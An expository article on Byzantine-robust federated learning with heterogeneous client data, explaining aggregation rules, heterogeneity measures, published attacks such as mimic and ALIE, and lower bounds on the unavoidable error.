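# Limits of Byzantine robustness when clients hold different data

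## What is Byzantine-robust federated learning, and how is client heterogeneity measured?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or institutions who hold them. Each participant, such as a phone or a hospital, uses its own records to compute a change to the shared model and sends only that change to a central server, which combines the changes into a new model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and treated unbalanced, dissimilar data as a defining characteristic of the setting. Participants' data differ because what one person types or photographs is not representative of what everyone does.

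Because the records stay where they are, the server cannot directly check the updates it receives. Some may come from faulty hardware or corrupted data, and some from a participant who wants to wreck the model. Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it may behave in any way, a term that goes back to a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. Byzantine-robust federated learning tries to produce a good model even though some participants are Byzantine, mostly by replacing the server's averaging step with a rule that limits the effect of outliers. However, an honest participant with unusual data also sends an outlying update.

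### One round of training

The literature calls the participants workers, machines, devices or agents; "clients" covers them all. Let there be n clients, and let the model be a vector θ of adjustable numbers. Client i has a loss Lᵢ(θ), the model's average error on that client's own data. The gradient ∇Lᵢ(θ) is the direction in which this loss rises fastest, so a small step against it lowers the loss. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, set out the basic loop, which they call robust distributed gradient descent:

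1. The server broadcasts the current model θₜ to all clients.
2. Each honest client computes ∇Lᵢ(θₜ) and sends it back. A Byzantine client sends any vector it likes.
3. The server applies an aggregation rule F to the n vectors and obtains a single vector Rₜ.
4. The server takes a step, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γRₜ, where γ is the learning rate.

Clients in deployed systems often do more work between messages. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) studies a version in which each client takes several gradient steps on its own data and sends the resulting model, and the server aggregates models instead of gradients. This makes more progress per round of communication. Most of the theory analyzes the simpler loop, in which clients send gradients.

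If F is the plain average, a single Byzantine client can control the result. For example, if two honest clients send the numbers 1 and 3, a third client can make the average 100 by sending 296, since (1 + 3 + 296)/3 = 100. For any other target U, it sends 3U − 4. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved more generally in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single Byzantine client can make the weighted sum of the clients' vectors equal any vector, whatever fixed nonzero weights the server uses and however long the vectors are. The server could stop the attack by setting that client's weight to zero, but it would first have to know which client is Byzantine.

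### The threat model and the honest loss

Let f be the number of Byzantine clients. The usual assumptions give these clients more power than most real attackers have. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, they know the aggregation rule and the vectors that all other clients send, and they may coordinate. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) gives the standard justification: a method that withstands such an adversary also withstands weaker ones. But a method that fails against it may still withstand real attackers, because an attack that needs every honest client's exact update may be impossible in practice.

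The model restricts the adversary by assuming that the server is reliable and that the same clients stay Byzantine throughout training. The second assumption matters because Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, showed that no algorithm converges to the optimum with noisy gradients if a different group of clients may turn Byzantine in each round. Robust rules also generally need to read individual updates, which conflicts with the cryptographic protocols commonly used for privacy, since these reveal only the sum of the updates. Pillutla and colleagues built their defense on such a protocol, so they assumed a weaker attacker that may send a false update but follows the protocol while the server aggregates.

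What should the server aim for? The average loss over all n clients makes no sense as a target, since f of those losses are whatever the attackers care to invent. The field's answer is the honest loss, the average over the n − f honest clients:

L(θ) = (1/(n − f)) · Σ Lᵢ(θ), summed over honest clients i.

The server must approximately minimize this function without knowing which clients belong in the sum. Allouah and colleagues call an algorithm (f, ε)-resilient if the honest loss of its output is within ε of the minimum. For neural networks, where finding a global minimum is generally infeasible, they instead require the squared length of the gradient of the honest loss to be at most ε. An honest client with very unusual data counts in L as much as any other, so a defense that discards its update makes an error by the field's standard, even if discarding it seems like a reasonable precaution.

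No algorithm can guarantee a bounded error once f reaches n/2. For example, if two of four clients are Byzantine, two clients might behave throughout as if the right answer were 0 and the other two as if it were 100. The right answer is 0 if the first pair is honest and 100 if the second pair is. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it produces the same output, which is at least 50 away from one of the two answers. The same argument works with any number larger than 100, so the error has no bound. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) gives the general result that later papers cite, and f < n/2 has become a standard assumption.

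### Five aggregation rules

For the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the middle of the n sorted values in each coordinate of the vectors. For the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, it drops the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analyzed both for clients with identically distributed data in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*.

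Four honest clients send 1, 2, 3 and 10, which average 4, and one Byzantine client sends 100. The plain average of all five values is 23.2. The median is 3, and the trimmed mean, after dropping 1 and 100, is (2 + 3 + 10)/3 = 5, so both are close to 4. If the attacker sends −100 instead, the median and the trimmed mean both become 2. The trimmed mean falls because the server now drops the honest 10 along with −100. With the median or trimmed mean, the attacker can't choose the result freely, but it can still influence which honest values count.

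The geometric median is the point whose total distance to the n vectors is smallest. Minimizing the total *squared* distance would give the plain average. Pillutla and colleagues use the geometric median because its output stays bounded as long as corrupted clients carry less than half the total weight, and because the server can compute it without knowing f.

Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum, which selects one of the vectors that clients sent. It scores each vector by the sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors and picks the vector with the lowest score. Counting only the nearest neighbors prevents an attack that needs just two colluding clients. One sends a distant vector, which shifts the overall average, and the other sends that shifted average, which would have the lowest score if distances to all vectors counted. The original guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n.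 *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) uses n − f − 1 neighbors instead, and this version works for every f below n/2. MultiKrum, a popular variant, averages several of the lowest-scoring vectors.

Centered clipping starts from a guess v of the right answer, normally the previous round's aggregate. The server takes each client's difference from v, shortens it to a fixed length τ if it is longer, and adds the average of the shortened differences to v:

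v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖).

Here xᵢ is client i's vector and ‖·‖ is ordinary length. One client can therefore shift the result by at most τ/n in a step, and every client keeps some influence. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed the rule in *Learning from History* and found that one step per round was often enough in practice.

### Sampling noise and heterogeneity

Honest clients would send different vectors even if all their data came from the same source, because each client usually estimates its gradient from a small random batch of its records. The resulting variance, σ², is the sampling noise. As Blanchard and colleagues note, averaging over a batch divides the standard deviation by the square root of the batch size, so a batch a hundred times larger has a hundredth of the variance. Heterogeneity is the disagreement caused by differences between the clients' data distributions,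 and larger batches do not remove it.

Suppose the loss on a data point x is ½(θ − x)², so that the gradient is θ − x and training estimates a mean. One client holds the values 0 and 2, and another holds 10 and 12. If each client draws a single value at random, its gradient has variance 1. If it averages over a hundred values drawn with replacement, the variance falls to 0.01. The two gradients are then close to θ − 1 and θ − 11, so they still differ by about 10. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) make the same point about image classification in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. Larger batches fix a failure of robust rules that occurs with tiny batches when clients' data are identically distributed, but they do not make the gradients more similar when each client's images come from different classes.

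Two hospitals that each draw fifty patients from the same population will still compute different gradients over their full records. Larger batches cannot remove this difference, but more patients would reduce it. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) analyzes this effect for linear regression, where the gradients split exactly into a part from real differences between the clients' underlying parameters, a part from estimating the inputs' covariance on a finite sample, and a part from label noise. The covariance part makes the spread of gradients grow with the model's current error, and its coefficient is inversely proportional to the number of fresh samples each client uses per round. Some of the apparent heterogeneity in a small experiment may therefore come from having too little data.

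Allouah and colleagues observe that when clients hold identical data, attackers can hide only in the sampling noise, which known techniques reduce. Those techniques help much less when honest clients hold different data.

### Gradient dissimilarity

If honest clients may differ without limit, no algorithm can guarantee anything, so every theorem in the field assumes some bound on how much they differ. The most common one is G-gradient dissimilarity. It requires that at every θ

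(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖² ≤ G²,

where the sum again runs over honest clients. In words, the mean squared distance of honest gradients from their average never exceeds G².

For the two clients above, the losses are ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ − 11)², up to constants. Their gradients are θ − 1 and θ − 11, and the average gradient is θ − 6. Each gradient lies 5 away from the average, so G² = 25. In general, for losses ½(θ − c₁)² and ½(θ − c₂)², G² = (c₁ − c₂)²/4. This value does not depend on the model θ, but only because the two losses have the same curvature.

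Allouah and colleagues show how easily this breaks. In least-squares regression with one parameter, let one client hold a single data point with input 1 and target 0, so its loss is ½θ². Let the other hold a point with input 0 and target 1, so its loss is ½ whatever θ is. The gradients are θ and 0, their average is θ/2, and their mean squared distance from it is θ²/4. That grows without limit as θ moves away from zero, and no finite G satisfies the condition. Since least-squares regression is about as basic as machine learning gets, they work with a weaker condition, (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity:

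(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇L(θ)‖².

This condition allows the spread to grow with the size of the honest clients' average gradient. In the regression example, the squared average gradient is also θ²/4, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1. Setting B = 0 gives the stricter condition.

G² bounds the clients' disagreement at the minimum of the honest loss, where the average gradient is zero and the B term vanishes. B limits how fast disagreement can grow away from that minimum, and it depends on how much the curvature of the loss differs between clients. For smooth convex client losses, Allouah and colleagues derive B² = 2L_max/μ − 1, where L_max bounds the curvature of every client's loss and μ is roughly the smallest curvature of the honest loss. This formula gives a safe value but can overstate the B² needed. In the regression example, it gives B² = 3, although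 B² = 1 is enough.

### The robustness coefficient

G and B describe the clients. A separate number describes the aggregation rule. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule F (f, κ)-robust if, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the average over S and the sum runs over S. The set S stands for the honest clients, and the inequality must hold for every candidate set because the server does not know the true one. On the right, κ multiplies the variance of the honest vectors. In the earlier example with the attacker at −100, the honest values 1, 2, 3 and 10 have variance 12.5 and the median misses their average by 2, a ratio of 4/12.5 = 0.32. The robustness coefficient is the largest such ratio over all possible inputs, a definition that Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues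 (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, made explicit. Many published values of κ are only upper bounds on it.

No rule has a coefficient below f/(n − 2f), as an example with five clients illustrates. Suppose f = 1, four clients send 0, and one sends 1. If the four clients that sent 0 are honest, the variance of their vectors is zero, so the output must be 0 to satisfy the inequality. But the honest clients could equally be the one that sent 1 and three of those that sent 0. Their average is then 1/4 and their variance 3/16, so the output 0 has squared error 1/16. The coefficient must therefore be at least (1/16)/(3/16) = 1/3, which is f/(n − 2f) for n = 5 and f = 1.

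A smaller κ keeps the trained model closer to the honest optimum. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that after T rounds of the training loop with full gradients, the squared honest gradient at the output is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks like 1/T. The factor 4 is an artifact of the proof, and *Robust Distributed Learning* proves sharper bounds. If half the honest clients have loss ½(θ − 1)² and the other half ½(θ − 11)², the honest optimum is 6, and one of these sharper bounds shows that long training ends within 5√κ of it. This bound is 2.9 for κ = 1/3, more than half the distance from the honest optimum to either group's own optimum, and 0.5 for κ = 0.01. If all honest clients had identical gradients, G would be zero, and the bound would shrink to zero as training continued for any finite κ.

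Authors write all these quantities in different letters. The left column below follows Allouah and colleagues, with σ² added for sampling noise.

| Symbol | Meaning | Notation elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of clients | m in Yin and colleagues, whose n counts data points per client |
| f | number of Byzantine clients | q in the bucketing paper of Karimireddy and colleagues |
| f/n | Byzantine share | δ in both papers of Karimireddy and colleagues; α in Yin and colleagues; ρ, as a share of weight, in Pillutla and colleagues |
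| σ² | sampling noise, summed over coordinates | dσ² in Blanchard and colleagues, for vectors of length d |
| G² | bound on the spread of honest gradients | ζ² in the bucketing paper of Karimireddy and colleagues |
| κ | robustness coefficient | cδ in both papers of Karimireddy and colleagues, who bound the expected error and measure spread by distances between pairs of clients |

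## Why do robust rules fail when clients hold different data?

Robust rules can fail on heterogeneous data even if every client is honest. In their bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues give an example with an odd number of clients, where odd-numbered clients hold −1 and even-numbered clients hold +1. With 11 clients, six hold −1 and five hold +1, so the average is −1/11, or about −0.09. But the median and the geometric median, which coincide for single numbers, are both −1.

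With f = 0, Krum scores each client by summing the squared distances to its nine nearest neighbors. A client with −1 has five neighbors at distance 0 and four at squared distance 4, so its score is 16. A client with +1 scores 20, so Krum returns −1 as well. Adding more clients doesn't help. With 1,001 clients, the average is about −0.001, and all three rules still return −1.

Suppose the clients now train a one-parameter model, where a client that holds x has loss ½(θ − x)². The six clients that hold −1 send the gradient θ + 1, and the five that hold 1 send θ − 1. The median gradient is θ + 1 in every round, so training ends at θ = −1. This is the best model for the six clients, and training would end there even without the other five.

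Robust rules return a value that is typical of most clients. This works when all data come from one source, because any honest client's gradient then approximates the honest average. When clients hold different data, the honest average may not be typical of any client. *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that Krum's guarantees assume that honest updates form a tight cluster, and that the geometric median of several clusters may not match any client's direction. The average may not match any client's direction either, but it gives every client equal weight. The geometric median, by contrast, stays at any point where more than half of the vectors coincide, however far away the rest are.

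Centered clipping, by contrast, gives the exact average in this example if the server starts from v = 0 with τ = 1. Every client's number is within 1 of 0, so the server clips none of them.

### Which digits did the models lose?

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the same effect on MNIST, a standard collection of images of the ten handwritten digits. They made each digit about half as common as the one before it, so the most common digit had roughly 500 times as many images as the rarest, and they thinned the test images in the same way. They then sorted the training images by digit and cut them into equal blocks, one per client. The paper's main text gives 20 clients and its appendix 24, all of them honest. Test accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

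| Rule, no attackers | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79 | 98.75 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 |
| Centered clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 |

The model trained with plain averaging learned the non-IID data without difficulty, so the robust rules caused the accuracy losses. According to the paper, models trained with Krum or either of the two medians learned only the two or three most common digits.

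The way the data is divided suggests why. The most common digit makes up about half of all images, so about ten of the 20 clients hold only that digit. About five hold only the second most common digit and two or three only the third, which leaves two or three clients for the other seven. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) shows that a client's gradient is roughly an average of one gradient per class, weighted by how common each class is in that client's data. A client with a single digit therefore pushes the model toward that digit alone, and the few clients with rare digits look like outliers.

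The accuracies understate this failure. A model that recognized only the two most common digits would score about 75% on a test set with these proportions, but about 20% on one with equal numbers of each digit. For a model that recognized only the three most common digits, the scores would be about 87% and 30%.

A recent experiment reproduced the finding for Krum but not for the median. In *PoCQ*, Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) trained a classifier with 20 clients on PathMNIST, a set of colon-tissue images in nine classes. They used a Dirichlet split, which draws each client's label proportions at random, with α = 0.5; smaller values make clients more different. Without attackers, Krum reached 45.53% on this non-IID data, against 69.53% on IID data. The plain average reached 77.57% on the non-IID data, the trimmed mean 76.89% and the coordinate-wise median 76.18%.

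At α = 0.5 many clients hold several classes, so their gradients overlap more than they did in the sorted MNIST data. The median's large loss on MNIST probably depends on the extreme split that sorting produced. Abed and colleagues attribute Krum's loss to the fact that it relies on a single client's update, and no client held representative data.

### The mimic attack

Attackers can also create an imbalance where the honest data have none. Karimireddy and colleagues designed the mimic attack for this purpose:

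1. For roughly the first pass over the data, the Byzantine clients record the honest updates and compute the direction in which these vary most.
2. They pick the honest client whose updates lie farthest along that direction.
3. From then on, every Byzantine client sends a copy of that client's update.

Suppose five honest clients send an update of +1 and five send −1, so the honest average is 0. If two attackers copy the +1 update, the server receives seven values of +1 and five of −1. The median becomes +1, while the plain average moves only to 2/12, or about 0.17. In general, when f of the n clients are attackers who all copy one honest update, the plain average moves f/n of the distance from the honest average to that update. A rule that returns the copied update, as the median does here, has an error equal to the full distance.

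The gap is large when updates have many coordinates. In a simulation, Karimireddy and colleagues gave each honest client a long random vector of +1s and −1s and let the attackers copy one of them. Krum and both medians had larger errors than the plain average at every setting they tried. Krum fails because two independent vectors of this kind are far apart, while the copies are at distance zero from each other and from their original, so the copied vector gets the best score and Krum selects it. With f = 5 attackers among n = 25 clients, Krum's squared error is (n/f)² = 25 times that of the average.

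No filter can remove the copy and keep the original, because the two are the same vector. A server could drop exact duplicates, and the system that Abed and colleagues propose detects them through a public record of updates. But attackers can add a little noise to each copy, and a server that also dropped near-duplicates would penalize honest clients with similar data. This inability to tell honest and Byzantine updates apart also sets a lower bound on the error of every algorithm.

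Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack with 20 honest clients and 5 attackers. All digits were equally common this time, but in the non-IID runs each honest client again held a block of the sorted images. Accuracy in percent:

| Rule, mimic attack | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.20 | 92.73 |
| Krum | 90.36 | 37.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80 | 64.27 |
| Geometric median | 92.92 | 78.93 |
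| Centered clipping | 93.16 | 91.53 |

On IID data the attack has little effect, because extra copies of a typical update don't over-represent any client. On non-IID data, the undefended average beat Krum by 55 points and the coordinate-wise median by 28. The geometric median's result is less certain because its reported spread was ±9.27 points over three runs.

These numbers are for the defenses as they stood in 2022, when Karimireddy and colleagues presented the paper at ICLR. The runs lasted only 600 steps, compared with 4,500 in the experiment without attackers, and used no momentum. Bucketing, the paper's remedy, recovers much of the loss. The attack is still in use; for example, *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) tests its method against mimic, ALIE, inner-product manipulation and a form of sign flipping.

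### A little is enough

Mimic exploits differences between clients directly, while ALIE keeps malicious updates within the spread of honest ones, whatever causes that spread. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) developed ALIE for IID data in *A Little Is Enough*. In each coordinate, the attackers compute the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates. They all send the mean shifted by z standard deviations, with z just small enough that this value becomes the median.

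With 5 attackers among 25 clients, the attackers need 8 honest values farther out than their own to make a majority of 13. Eight is 40% of the 20 honest clients. In a normal distribution, 40% of values lie more than 0.25 standard deviations below the mean, so the attackers can place their values at that distance (z = 0.25), as in the experiments of Karimireddy and colleagues. When there are more attackers, they need fewer honest values beyond their own. With 24 attackers among 50 clients they need only two, and Baruch and colleagues calculate z = 1.75 by treating those two as a share of all 50 clients. Counting only the 26 honest clients, as Karimireddy and colleagues do, would give about 1.43.

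A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation is harmless if honest clients nearly agree. It can reverse the direction of training if they don't. Suppose the honest average gradient in one coordinate is 0.1, the honest values follow a normal distribution, and 5 of 25 clients shift their value downward by 0.25 standard deviations:

| Honest standard deviation | Attackers' value, which is also the median | Plain average of all 25 |
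|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.095 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 1 | −0.15 | 0.05 |

In the last row the median has the wrong sign, so the server moves this parameter in a direction that increases the honest clients' loss. The plain average still has the right sign because the attackers have only a fifth of the weight. Larger batches reduce only the part of the spread that comes from sampling noise, and the attackers can push in the same direction every round.

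Krum fares no better against this attack. If the standard deviation is the same in every coordinate, the squared distance between two honest updates is on average twice the honest variance. Between an honest update and an attacker's update, it is only 1 + z² times the variance, or 1.06 times for z = 0.25, and the attackers' updates are identical to one another. The attackers' update therefore tends to get the best score.

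Abed and colleagues measured this effect with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. On non-IID data, ALIE updates had an average similarity of 0.692 to a reference direction computed from other clients' updates, while honest updates averaged 0.226. A detector that looks for deviation from the consensus would therefore be more likely to reject an honest client than an attacker. Abed and colleagues' detector caught no ALIE updates in this setting.

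Even so, the damage was small. With 4 attackers among 20 clients, the plain average lost half a point of accuracy and ended at 77.02%, above the trimmed mean (76.22%) and the coordinate-wise median (75.07%). Krum's accuracy rose from 45.53% without attackers to 55.28% with them, probably because a vector near the honest average, even a slightly shifted one, is a better update than one that any single client computes from its own data.

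Heterogeneity also makes one version of ALIE harder to carry out. Baruch and colleagues point out that if all data come from one source, attackers can estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates from the clients they control, without seeing those updates. When clients hold different data, that estimate may be poor.

### Reversed gradients

A rule can return a vector close to the honest average gradient and still move the model in a direction that increases the honest loss. A small step lowers that loss only if the aggregate has a positive inner product with the honest average gradient, meaning the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. The inner-product manipulation attack in *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) is designed to make this product negative. The attackers send the honest average multiplied by −ε, where ε sets the strength of the attack.

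In their small example, three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, which came from an honest client but has the opposite sign from the honest average. The attack works because the honest values already differ in sign.

Xie and colleagues prove a general version for the case where attackers fall just short of half the clients (n − 2f = 1). The attackers can reverse the median's expected direction if, in every coordinate, the honest average gradient is smaller than the honest standard deviation divided by √(n − f − 1). With 12 attackers among 25 clients, this threshold is about 0.29 standard deviations. The theorem assumes that all honest clients have the same expected gradient, so the standard deviation measures sampling noise. But the underlying inequality also holds for fixed numbers, since the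 smallest of N numbers always lies at least their standard deviation divided by √(N − 1) below their mean, so the argument carries over to clients whose data differ. As training approaches the minimum of the honest loss, the average gradient shrinks toward zero, but the individual clients' gradients do not.

Large reversed vectors are effective against the median, and small ones are effective against Krum. Suppose the honest vectors have average g and variance V, and the attackers send −εg. The squared distance between two honest vectors is about 2V, and between an honest vector and an attacker's it is about V + (1 + ε)²‖g‖². Once V exceeds (1 + ε)²‖g‖², the attackers' vectors are closer to the honest vectors than the honest vectors are to each other. In *SWB-DM* (2026), Krum with 2 attackers among 10 clients reached 51.15% accuracy under ALIE and 10% under inner-product manipulation, which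 is chance level for ten classes. Both cases met Krum's formal requirement, n > 2f + 2.

A weak reversed gradient barely affects the plain average. With ε = 0.1 and 5 attackers among 25 clients, the setting of Karimireddy and colleagues, the server gets 0.78 times the honest average. The step is shorter but has the right direction. The attackers would need ε > 4 to reverse it, and an attacker who knows that the server averages would choose a larger ε.

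Sign flipping is a similar but cruder attack. Each Byzantine client sends the negative of its own gradient or, in some papers, of the honest average. Flipping the sign does not change the vector's length, so checking the length does not reveal the attack. Abed and colleagues found that with 4 flippers among 20 clients, the coordinate-wise median beat the plain average by 1.5 points on IID data, 77.21% to 75.67%. On non-IID data both fell to about 68%, and the median's advantage shrank to 0.2 points.

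### Flipped labels

In a label-flipping attack, the Byzantine clients follow the training procedure but use wrong labels. For MNIST, they usually relabel digit y as 9 − y, so images of 2 are labeled 7. The resulting gradients are wrong but have ordinary sizes, which limits the harm they can do to an average.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) proved this observation in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*. Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned gradient and the honest average gradient, and ξ the largest distance between an honest gradient and that average. Up to constant factors, the squared gradient that remains after long training is at most (f/n)²A² for the plain average and (f/n)²ξ²/(1 − 2f/n)² for the trimmed mean. If honest clients differ so much that ξ is about as large as A, the plain average has the smaller bound, and the gap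 grows as f/n approaches one half. Peng and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on the plain average by more than a constant factor in this case.

In their experiments, one of ten clients had flipped labels. When each client held a single class, the plain average was the most accurate of the rules they compared, which included the trimmed mean and centered clipping. The order changed on IID data, where the average was clearly the least accurate in the simplest model, softmax regression on MNIST. However, the single-class split is an odd test because, with ten classes and ten clients, the poisoned client was apparently the only one with images of its class, so no rule could have learned that class from correct labels.

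The theorem also depends on attackers following the procedure. A client that can send anything could make A arbitrarily large, which would make the bound for the average useless.

### Attacks on which averaging does worse

A server does not know which attack it will face, so a defense's worst result over many attacks matters more than its result on any one. *ProDiGy* (2025) reports these worst results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 3 attackers among 10 clients. On IID data, Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians kept about 80% accuracy. On non-IID data, the established rules often fell to about 10%, no better than guessing.

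Averaging is still unsafe, because a single client can control the average. *Secure and Private Federated Learning* (2025) found that Krum and its variants were more accurate than averaging on non-IID data from a sentiment classification dataset when attackers injected noise. They failed under label flipping, and failed worse on non-IID data than on IID data.

Krum also did well in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026), which simulated four airline operators whose engines develop different faults. One attack planted a backdoor, a pattern of sensor readings that makes the model miss an imminent failure. With plain averaging, the attack succeeded 94.9% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary data hardly changed. Krum cut the success rate by about a factor of ten.

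When two of the four operators colluded, the trimmed mean and the median worked no better than having no defense, and only Krum withstood the attack. No algorithm has a guarantee once half of the clients are malicious, and the server ran Krum with f = 1, which assumes a single attacker. Krum's success therefore depended on the particular attack. Mitra and colleagues expect that an attacker who poisons only a few critical layers of the model would get past it.

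## What error can no algorithm avoid?

The argument that rules out any guarantee once f reaches n/2 also proves a minimum error for every algorithm when there are fewer attackers. It again compares two scenarios that look identical to the server but have different right answers, so any answer the server gives is wrong in at least one of them.

### Ten clients and two right answers

Suppose a server knows that two of its ten clients are Byzantine, but not which two. Client i has the loss ½(θ − cᵢ)², so its own best model is cᵢ. Clients 1 and 2 behave as if c = 4, and the other eight behave as if c = 0. Two explanations fit:

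| | Clients 1–2 (c = 4) | Clients 3–8 (c = 0) | Clients 9–10 (c = 0) | Honest optimum | G² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | honest | honest | Byzantine | 1 | 3 |
| Scenario B | Byzantine | honest | honest | 0 | 0 |

In scenario A, the honest optimum is (4 + 4)/8 = 1. Two honest gradients lie 3 away from the honest average and six lie 1 away, so G² = (2·9 + 6·1)/8 = 3. In scenario B, the honest clients agree exactly.

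Any output θ is at least 0.5 away from at least one of 0 and 1. The gradient of the honest loss is θ − 1 in scenario A and θ in scenario B, so in at least one scenario the squared gradient is at least 0.25 and the honest loss exceeds its minimum by at least 0.125. An output of 0.5 has the smallest worst-case error, but it is wrong in both scenarios. Randomizing doesn't help. For example, a server that flips a coin between 0 and 1 has an expected squared error of 0.5 in each scenario, twice the error of always answering 0.5.

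The same calculation works for any n and any f below n/2. Let f clients behave as if c = z and the rest as if c = 0. If the first n − f clients are honest, their optimum is fz/(n − f) and G² = f(n − 2f)z²/(n − f)². If the last n − f are honest, their optimum is 0. The output misses one of these optima by at least half the distance between them, so in that scenario

squared honest gradient ≥ ¼ · f/(n − 2f) · G².

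For the ten clients, this is ¼ · ⅓ · 3 = 0.25.

### The general theorem

In their bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there are n client losses, with gradient dissimilarity at most G², on which the expected squared gradient of the honest loss is at least of order (f/n)G². These losses are μ-strongly convex (their curvature is at least μ everywhere), and the honest loss ends at least of order (f/n)G²/μ above its minimum.

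In the proof's first scenario all n clients are honest, and in the second f of them are Byzantine. For the ten clients above, the two optima are 0.8 and 0, so the output misses one of them by at least 0.4. An algorithm designed to tolerate two attackers may therefore have this error even when there are none. The proof gives a constant of ¼ for both the squared gradient and the loss. The quadratic losses it uses actually give ⅛ for the loss, but this does not change the order of the bound.

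In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues compare two scenarios, each with exactly f Byzantine clients, as in the table. When B = 0, their theorem shows that the honest loss exceeds its minimum by at least (1/8μ) · f/(n − 2f) · G². This bound is 0.125 for the ten clients. A positive B raises the bound and lowers the share of attackers that any algorithm can tolerate.

The factors f/n and f/(n − 2f) are almost equal when attackers are rare. With 5 attackers among 100 clients, they are 0.05 and 0.056. With 40 attackers they are 0.4 and 2, and with 49 they are 0.49 and 24.5. The second factor grows so quickly because, when attackers make up nearly half the clients, the same reports can fit two possible honest groups that each nearly agree internally but have very different optima. If 49 clients report z and 51 report 0, the 51 honest clients may be all those reporting 0, so their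 optimum is 0. They may also be the 49 reporting z and two of those reporting 0, so they disagree very little and their optimum is close to z.

### Why more computation does not help

The Byzantine clients in these scenarios follow the training procedure with a made-up loss. At every model the server broadcasts, they send the gradient that an honest client with that loss would send. The server therefore receives the same messages in both scenarios throughout training. Even with every client's complete loss function, it could not determine which eight to average.

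For this reason, Karimireddy and colleagues stress that their bound does not depend on how many gradients the clients compute or how long the algorithm runs. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi and Peng, 2025) splits the total error into a Byzantine error, which never vanishes when clients hold different data, and an optimization error, which becomes arbitrarily small with enough gradient computations. Shi and Peng also prove lower bounds on how many computations this takes.

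Recruiting more clients doesn't help either if the Byzantine share stays the same. With 200 attackers among 1,000 clients, f/(n − 2f) is still ⅓.

The server can reduce its error if it knows that particular clients are honest. If it knew that client 1 was honest, the honest optimum would be 1 if client 2 was honest too and 0.5 if it was not, so an output of 0.75 would be at most 0.25 away. If it knew that both were honest, it could output 1 with no error, even without identifying the two attackers among the other eight.

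### Earlier results on redundancy

Researchers in distributed optimization ran into the same limit when they asked when a server can find the honest optimum exactly. Su and Vaidya introduced the problem in 2016 and showed that an exact solution is impossible in general, as *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* recounts. They proposed the weaker goal of minimizing some weighted average of the honest losses, with possibly unequal weights. An output of 0 in scenario A meets this goal, but only if clients 1 and 2 get zero weight.

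Gupta and Vaidya later found the exact condition, called 2f-redundancy. It requires that removing up to f clients from any group of n − f leaves the group's optimum unchanged. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) uses the same necessary condition for decentralized algorithms. The honest clients in scenario A violate 2f-redundancy, because removing clients 1 and 2 moves their optimum from 1 to 0.

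In *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, Liu, Gupta and Vaidya relax the condition. Let ε be the largest distance that the optimum of any group of n − f clients can move when up to f of them leave. They prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an output closer than ε to the honest optimum, even if the server knows every client's loss function.

For scenario A, ε is 1, twice the error of 0.5 found above. Their proof gets the larger number by placing the attackers on the opposite side:

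1. Clients 1 and 2 report c = 4, clients 3 to 8 report c = 0, and clients 9 and 10 report c = −4.
2. If clients 1 to 8 are honest, the optimum is 1. If clients 3 to 10 are honest, it is −1. G² is 3 in both cases.
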